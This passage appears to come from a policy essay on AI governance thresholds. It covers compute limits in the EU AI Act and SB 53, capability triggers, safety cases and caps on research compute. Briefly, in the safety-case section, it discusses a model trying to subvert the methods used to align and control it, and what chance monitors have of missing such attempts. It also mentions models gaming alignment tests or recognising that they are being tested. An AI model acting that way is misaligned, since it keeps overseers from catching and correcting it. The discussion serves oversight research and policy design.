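|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ (a presumption) | no test | evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | over 10²⁶ | no test | publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million | the same, and publish and follow a safety framework |
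| New York RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million | publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For most language models, a good approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European line and below the American ones, and Meta could have worked this out before it switched on a single chip. It could not have known in advance what the model would score on a test of biology or hacking.

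Large training runs are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at 40% of its top speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of them running for three months. Caputo points out that regulators can track the chips and electricity such runs need, and that the burden falls on a few rich companies rather than on the people who use their models.

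The number of operations also used to be a fair guide to capability. An article by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind reports that pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. More pretraining compute meant larger models trained on more text, and these were usually more capable.

None of this explains why the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification for either figure in any of the policies that used them. At the time, no model in public use had passed 10²⁶, so the American threshold was a guess about future models.

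### The same capability for less

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much compute each year to reach a given capability. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then two years later it takes

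10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴.

That is also below the European threshold, which the compute needed for the capability would have crossed after about 15 months. The training would also be much easier to hide, because about 900 H100s could do it in three months.

The sixfold rate is uncertain, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ |
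|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The last row uses an estimate from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter objected that the figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This is a good objection to using the figure to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a regulator may care more about how soon someone else can match a given model with less compute, which is easier when the original model is inefficient.

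Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. A copy could therefore need more compute than the gain a leading company measures on its largest models suggests.

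Comparisons of model size can also exaggerate the change. Hooker notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many weights. But Meta trained its model on about four times as much text, so by the formula above, training it took roughly a fifth as many operations. That is still a large reduction, but much smaller than the difference in size suggests.

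### Operations that count for more, or not at all

Adding up operations treats them all as equally useful. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made from it by adding reinforcement learning worth less than 10% of the original compute. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also thinks for longer before answering. The same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Under California's rule, a developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add a tenth as much reinforcement learning, and stay just under the line at 9.9 × 10²⁵. (Limits on perplexity have a similar blind spot.)

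Other operations may be left out of the total. When a developer distils a model from a stronger one, most rules count the student's training but not the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the compute. Developers also use models to write training data, which took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The European total includes this compute, but the total in the 2023 American order did not. The models that grade answers during reinforcement learning also take a lot of compute, and Epoch AI found that regulators don't count it.

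Training thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model after it is trained. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-millionth of California's threshold. So a customer can unlock a serious hacking ability with an amount of compute that would be negligible even if it were added to the training total.

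### Frontier models under the line

The clearest evidence so far that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss leading models came on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point that day. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

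Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that the word "most" in the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. Anthropic hasn't published a compute figure for each model, so outsiders can't tell which ones would fall under SB 53. If at least one does, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but the law wouldn't require it to publish a report on a new model that stayed below the threshold, however capable that model was.

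IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays McCandlish's view that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. That belief could help Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares, but asking for a stricter rule on its own products is not an obvious way to profit from it.

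Compute still matters despite these figures. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The thresholds measure only the compute used in the final training run, but a company also needs compute for experiments and for serving customers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that if compute grows only as fast as OpenAI had planned, agents could reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than METR's trend implies.

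### Compute and Rostow's investment rate

Rostow's 10% investment rate is the same type of proxy as a compute threshold. Both use an easily measured input to stand in for a change in kind, which is self-sustaining growth for investment and dangerous new abilities for compute.

An input can stand in for a result only while the rate at which it produces that result stays about the same. Under the Harrod-Domar rule, the 10% investment rate gives growth of 2.9% a year only if *k*, the capital needed for each extra unit of output, is 3.5. If *k* is 2, an economy gets the same growth by investing 5.7%. A better training algorithm similarly lowers the compute needed for a capability, and checking which models cross the 10²⁶ threshold would not reveal that change.

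Kuznets's figures showed that a 10% investment rate did not reliably mark take-off, since Britain industrialized well below it and Argentina spent decades above it without a take-off. Compute thresholds can similarly miss capable models and include weaker ones. Some frontier Claude models are under California's threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B is over Europe's even though smaller models have since outperformed it.

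Compute has better evidence behind it. Researchers can train models that differ only in scale, an experiment economists can't run on countries, and the models' prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as scale increases. But a smooth curve gives no reason to expect anything special at 10²⁶ operations, so the case that compute causes capability is much stronger than the case for any particular threshold.

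The incentives also differ, because governments that believed Rostow tried to raise investment, whereas a company has a reason to keep its compute total below the legal threshold. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warns that loosely specified totals leave loopholes. For instance, a developer might shift work from the training run, which is counted, to data preparation. Efficient training also saves money, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had stayed under the threshold on purpose.

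### A first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they were meant as an inexpensive first screen, not as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that crossing one should lead to closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

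The defence works well against the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, since a false alarm may lead to nothing more than an evaluation. It is much weaker against the complaint about Claude, because nobody takes a second look at a model that the filter misses.

A fixed threshold also gets worse in both respects over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Because raising it would let more efficient frontier models escape, no single threshold can solve both problems, and Anthropic wants California to lower its threshold instead.

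Missing a capable model matters less if the law has another way to cover it. The European Commission can classify a model that falls below its threshold, but under California's SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model, whatever it can do. Caputo still expects the European threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials can't evaluate every general-purpose model and need some way to choose.

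California's compute threshold is only loosely a first filter, because crossing it leads to a published report rather than a government evaluation. The law also exempts developers with lower revenue from the fuller duties, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three considerations favour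 a compute threshold. The recommendations must also reflect new technology and research, but the law doesn't require the department to check how many dangerous models a definition would miss.

That question would become more pressing under the proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement by the Governor of California. They include state safety standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. At present, a frontier model that falls below the threshold is exempt from a reporting requirement and a duty to disclose incidents. If the state used the same threshold to decide which models to test, such a model could also be exempt from testing.

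## How governance thresholds could be designed instead

A threshold is meant to prevent some harm, so its designers should begin by naming that harm. Frameworks that rank AI systems by general capability don't do this, and neither do laws that set thresholds by the number of training operations.

### Naming the harm

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of older industries that limit harm directly. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies mostly base their thresholds on capability instead, as a proxy for risk. The paper argues that this makes safeguards hard to justify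 or adjust, because nobody has tied them to a particular accident.

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that scores at least 80 out of 100 on a hacking test. A developer can't tell from the score alone which safeguards it needs. If the regulator adds that the aim is to stop a gang without expert hackers from shutting down a hospital's network, the developer can check whether its filters would stop such a gang. The regulator can also raise the threshold if hospitals become much harder to attack.

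Nobody can calculate these risks for AI the way aviation engineers can for aircraft. Those engineers have decades of failure records, and nothing comparable exists for AI-assisted attacks, so a limit of one in a billion would be a made-up number. Regulators shouldn't copy aviation's limits yet, but they can describe a harm without knowing its probability. A more lasting problem is that nobody can name every harm in advance. Some harms also don't depend on high scores. A hiring system with low scores can still discriminate, so preventing that takes other kinds of rules.

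Companies often assess only how much risk a new model adds beyond what is already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release adds 10% to the existing risk, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), even though each passes a rule that allows a 10% increase. A limit on total risk would eventually block further releases.

### Two systems with the same average

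Imagine that a regulator tests two systems for three dangerous abilities and blocks any system whose average is above 65.

| | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Both pass. But if 80 is the score at which a system could help that gang attack a hospital, A is dangerous, and its weakness in biology doesn't make it any safer. A separate cyber trigger at 80 would apply to A but not to B.

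No limit on the average can separate the two systems. Changing the weights can, but only if the extra weight happens to fall on the right ability. If cyber counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A scores 67.5 and fails. But under the same weights, a system with 30 on cyber, 90 on biology and 60 on autonomy scores 52.5 and passes.

Separate triggers work only if they can fire in any order. If the regulator ran the cyber test only on systems that had reached 70 on autonomy, it would never have found A's score of 90. The objection is that running every test takes too long, since a thorough biology trial can take months and most models would fail it. Testers can reasonably skip a hard test when a model fails an easier one that the harder ability depends on. For instance, a model that can't run a command on a computer can't carry out a network attack by itself. Testers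 need a reason like this for each test they skip, and the order in which earlier models acquired the abilities isn't a good enough reason.

Separate triggers can miss dangerous combinations. A system with 75 on everything would set off none of three triggers at 80, though a long, unattended attack might need several of these abilities at once. A regulator could add a trigger for systems that score at least 70 on all three. (The average, for once, would also have caught this system.)

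More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors are independent, the model has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Using several tests for the same harm, and acting only when at least two flag the model, can reduce the problem. Suppose each of three cyber tests flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, again with independent errors. The two-flag rule would then catch about 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 3% of harmless ones.

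| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three tests | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 90% | 3% |

Requiring two of three tests to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on one test, as long as the tests fail independently. They won't if all three use the same poor harness, or if the model can recognize all three as tests, so it helps to include different kinds of evidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends triggers based on patterns of incidents and signs of misuse as well as on capabilities.

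A more basic objection is that the tests aren't good enough. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play", and Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Combining several weak tests doesn't fix this. But reporting a range, such as 72 to 88, would at least show that testers don't know whether a system has reached a threshold of 80. The rule should specify in advance what happens when the range includes the threshold, because a company that wants to release the system will otherwise choose the lower end.

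### Starting before the danger line

If the danger line is a score of 80, a developer who waits for that score before starting work on a safeguard will be late. If the score rises by 2 points a month and the safeguard takes 9 months to build, work must begin 2 × 9 = 18 points below the line, at 62. If the test can also understate the true score by up to 5 points, a measured score of 57 could mean a true score of 62, so work should begin at 57. System B scored 60 on cyber, so it may operate, but its developer should already be building the safeguard.

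This calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace. METR's estimates of the speedup in progress at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. If the old pace was 2 points a month, the new one would be between 2.6 and 6, and the developer would have to start work between 23 and 54 points below the line, not counting any margin for test error. At 6 points a month, a developer who started at 62 would reach 80 in three months, with six months of work left to do.

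At the cautious end of that range, developers would have to start work on almost every safeguard at once. Many would prove unnecessary or badly designed, as Anthropic said of the controls it had specified for future models. A regulator can avoid much of this waste by requiring less at the early trigger than at the danger line. At 57, a developer might only have to write a design, hire people and order equipment. At 80, it would need a working safeguard or would have to withhold the system. Scores can also jump, so it makes sense to repeat the tests after each major stage of training as well as at regular intervals.

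### The system around the model

Two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer whose most capable agent has no secret information about making biological weapons, but whose second, much weaker model has some. If the agent can query the weaker model, testing each model separately will miss the risk.

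Access matters as well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds govern what developers must do but mostly leave open who may obtain the capability. System A might be acceptable if only vetted security firms can use it and the developer records their use, but unacceptable as a free download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. For example, a risk may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs the model.

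Nobody can test every combination of model, software and user, and customers build new ones every day. A practical compromise is to test the most powerful set-up that the developer offers or that a skilled customer could cheaply build, and to test again when the developer adds tools or widens access. These tests would still miss some combinations, so developers and regulators need incident reports too. This approach also would not depend on risk always rising with capability, which is untrue of systems that rely on a person to catch their mistakes.

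### How cautious to be

Even perfect knowledge of a test's error rates wouldn't settle where to put the trigger. Suppose testers put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Holding back a harmless model costs *C*, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of *L*. Holding the model back is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

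Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model would do 9 times as much harm as holding back a safe one should hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. For someone who thinks it would do 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1%. If testers estimate a 5% chance, the two will disagree about whether to release the model, even if they agree on all the facts.

Companies now mostly make this judgement themselves, and they would receive much of the revenue from a release but bear only part of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public, for example through panels that include people from outside the industry. Any cut-off implies a value for avoiding a catastrophe, even if the company that picks it never writes that value down. A panel couldn't estimate this value reliably, but it would at least have to state its choice and its reasons.

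### Who decides, and who may change the rule

Anthropic's policy uses words such as "expect" and "plausibly" without specifying whose expectations count or what evidence is enough. This is partly why Anthropic and Cotra could disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

A rule can specify both before anyone knows the result. It can also make testing compulsory and treat a missing or ambiguous result as if the threshold had been crossed. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that duties triggered by dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for them. That reason is much weaker if failing to look has the same consequences as finding a dangerous property.

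Whoever decides whether an AI system has crossed a threshold shouldn't have a stake in the result. Aguilera Briones compares definitions of AGI to safety standards, which are suspect if the regulated firm wrote them, however good their technical content. But few people outside AI companies know enough to judge. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a compromise under consideration in the American government, in which an industry body would set rules that bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise the body, and members could appeal its decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. The body would have the industry's expertise, but the largest companies might come to control it.

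Thresholds also need a way to change, because a fixed number goes out of date. But a threshold that developers can easily loosen offers little protection. One solution is to give every threshold a review date, keep it in force until a replacement takes effect, and require outside approval for any change that weakens it. In the United States, courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses, so lawmakers who want an agency to update a number would be wise to say so explicitly in the law.

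### Safety cases

A regulator could drop fixed triggers and require a safety case for each system, which it would then accept or reject.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes what a case about one danger would have to establish. The danger is that a model tries to subvert the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The developer would have to make four claims:

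1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model isn't inclined to it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The third claim is only as reliable as the fourth. If a company's monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, a model that tried three times would have a 1 in 8 chance of leaving a clean record. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with deep and lasting access. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it wants to become such an evaluator, but that doesn't affect the point about monitoring.

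Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders could check such cases yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game the test. She proposes that companies and outside investigators produce and publish far more evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could help set standards, and anyone could tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one.

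This objection is persuasive for claims about loss of control, where the science is young, but less so for narrower claims, such as a claim that a filter blocks certain requests. Publication also has limits. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study.

### Rules for developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise because a failure in a bank's daily procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory.

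A developer-based rule avoids some difficult questions about counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count a training run twice if it fails and restarts, and what "training compute" would mean for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. The rule can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as a spy stealing an important algorithm. Companies' spending also changes more slowly than their models do.

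A spending threshold can identify the companies likely to reach the frontier first, but not those that will follow. If training costs for a given capability fall sixfold a year, a model that costs $600 million to train today could cost about $17 million in two years, when many companies below the threshold could afford it. A spending rule works best for deciding which companies to supervise. It can't determine when one of them needs a particular safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it can, and they accept that some requirements will still concern models.

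### How much of the research AI does

Other proposals track AI's contribution to its own development, because the greatest fear is that research will speed up beyond people's ability to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

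The share of work that AI performs is a misleading guide to how much it speeds up a project. Suppose the tasks in a project follow one another, AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does half the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes 10 times as fast, and at 95%, 20 times. Going from 90% to 95% therefore adds more speed than the first 50 percentage points, and when the share is this high, a measurement error of a few points could hide a doubling of speed.

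Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, give another reason for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They note that most evaluations of AI's research ability use tasks with easily verified answers, where AI has improved fastest. In their first tests on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

Analysts can also disagree about why research has sped up. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, assuming that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers correspondingly more computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on that computing power would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

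### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would first record every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals after an outside audit. In the paper's example disclosure, the share is about 66%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by a year, but they call the delay "most likely insufficient" unless governments use it to agree on something more durable.

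Tadepalli uses a simple model that makes it possible to check the size of the effect. Software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the total would slow software progress to about half its former rate, because

(15/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51.

The slowdown would be greater if AI agents did much of the labour, since the cap also covers the compute that runs them. But the cap is a percentage, so the amount of compute it allows grows as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute tripled every year, 15% of it would be as much compute as the original 66% after about 16 months.

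Unlike a limit on perplexity, the cap would also restrict reinforcement learning. The cap's main weakness is that capability research is hard to define, so companies could call it "safety" or "product development". They could also run it on chips they don't report. In the longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. They recommend that companies report the figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties, such as financial disclosures.

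In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses risky work. The simplest definition, counting everything a company does, would be easy to audit but would also restrict safety research and outside access to models, so they accept a more complicated one.

### Preparing society

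Every proposal so far tries to control developers. Kapoor and colleagues think society also has to prepare for capable AI that is widely available. They call resilience, which means making society harder to damage and quicker to recover, the most neglected defence. Software companies can repair flaws faster, firms that make DNA to order can check what customers want it for, and hospitals can practise working without their computers. These measures help no matter who built the AI or whether anyone tested it.

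Resilience also affects where thresholds should be set. If hospitals repair the weaknesses that a system scoring 80 could exploit, causing the same harm might take a system scoring 90. A regulator who had specified the harm that the threshold was meant to prevent could then justify raising it.

But preparations can be slow. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. If a model gains a dangerous ability in three months and hospitals need three years to replace old equipment, thresholds have to provide protection until the equipment is replaced. Resilience is also a weaker defence against some dangers than others, since hospitals can restore files from a backup but can't undo the deaths in an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues don't present resilience as a replacement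 for other defences, and their article launches a research programme rather than reporting results from one.

### The case for a bright line

All these refinements make a rule harder to apply. A driver caught speeding can't avoid a fine by showing that the car has good brakes. A simple limit is crude, but anyone can apply it, and it leaves little to argue about. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, makes this case for training compute, which is relatively easy to define, measure and verify.

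Companies' own policies show the problem with thresholds that leave room for argument. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, asserts that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years. A bright line can't stop a company from changing its policy, but it makes the change obvious. Putting the line in law also takes that choice away from the company.

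Simple lines also help rivals cooperate, because each can see whether the others are complying. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Any confirmed test there would be a violation, whatever its size. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but each side could only estimate the size of the other's tests from a distance. The American government later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the American method overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. The treaty didn't take effect until 1990, after the two sides agreed on better ways to measure tests.

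A numerical threshold is therefore a bright line only if others can measure the quantity more precisely than the dispute requires. Koonin (2026) argues that verification is fundamentally harder for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. CSET's view of compute can still be right about companies that a government can inspect. But a treaty between rival states would face problems like those of 1974, and a limit on a capability score would probably face worse ones.

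A single threshold is better than a profile when a mistake in either direction has minor consequences, when rivals have to check on each other, or when there is no time to build good tests. It works well for deciding which models to test, for example, because testing a harmless model wastes some money but harms nobody. A profile is better when a requirement is expensive and needs to match the specific danger. Filters for biology questions, for instance, do little to stop a cyberattack.

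A regulator could require regular testing from any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year or trains a model above a compute threshold, and could add other developers when evidence of danger appears. The tests would then determine which safeguards each system needs, with a separate trigger for each type of harm. If a system reached a trigger without the required safeguard, the regulator could simply prohibit its release.

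The public could still have a simple label, as long as it reflects the strictest duty that any test triggers rather than an average. "Red" could mean that a system needs a finished safeguard before release, and "amber" that its developer must start building one. System A would be red because of its cyber score, and system B would be amber. The label would rank developers' duties rather than the systems' intelligence or closeness to AGI, since two red systems might be dangerous in entirely different ways.
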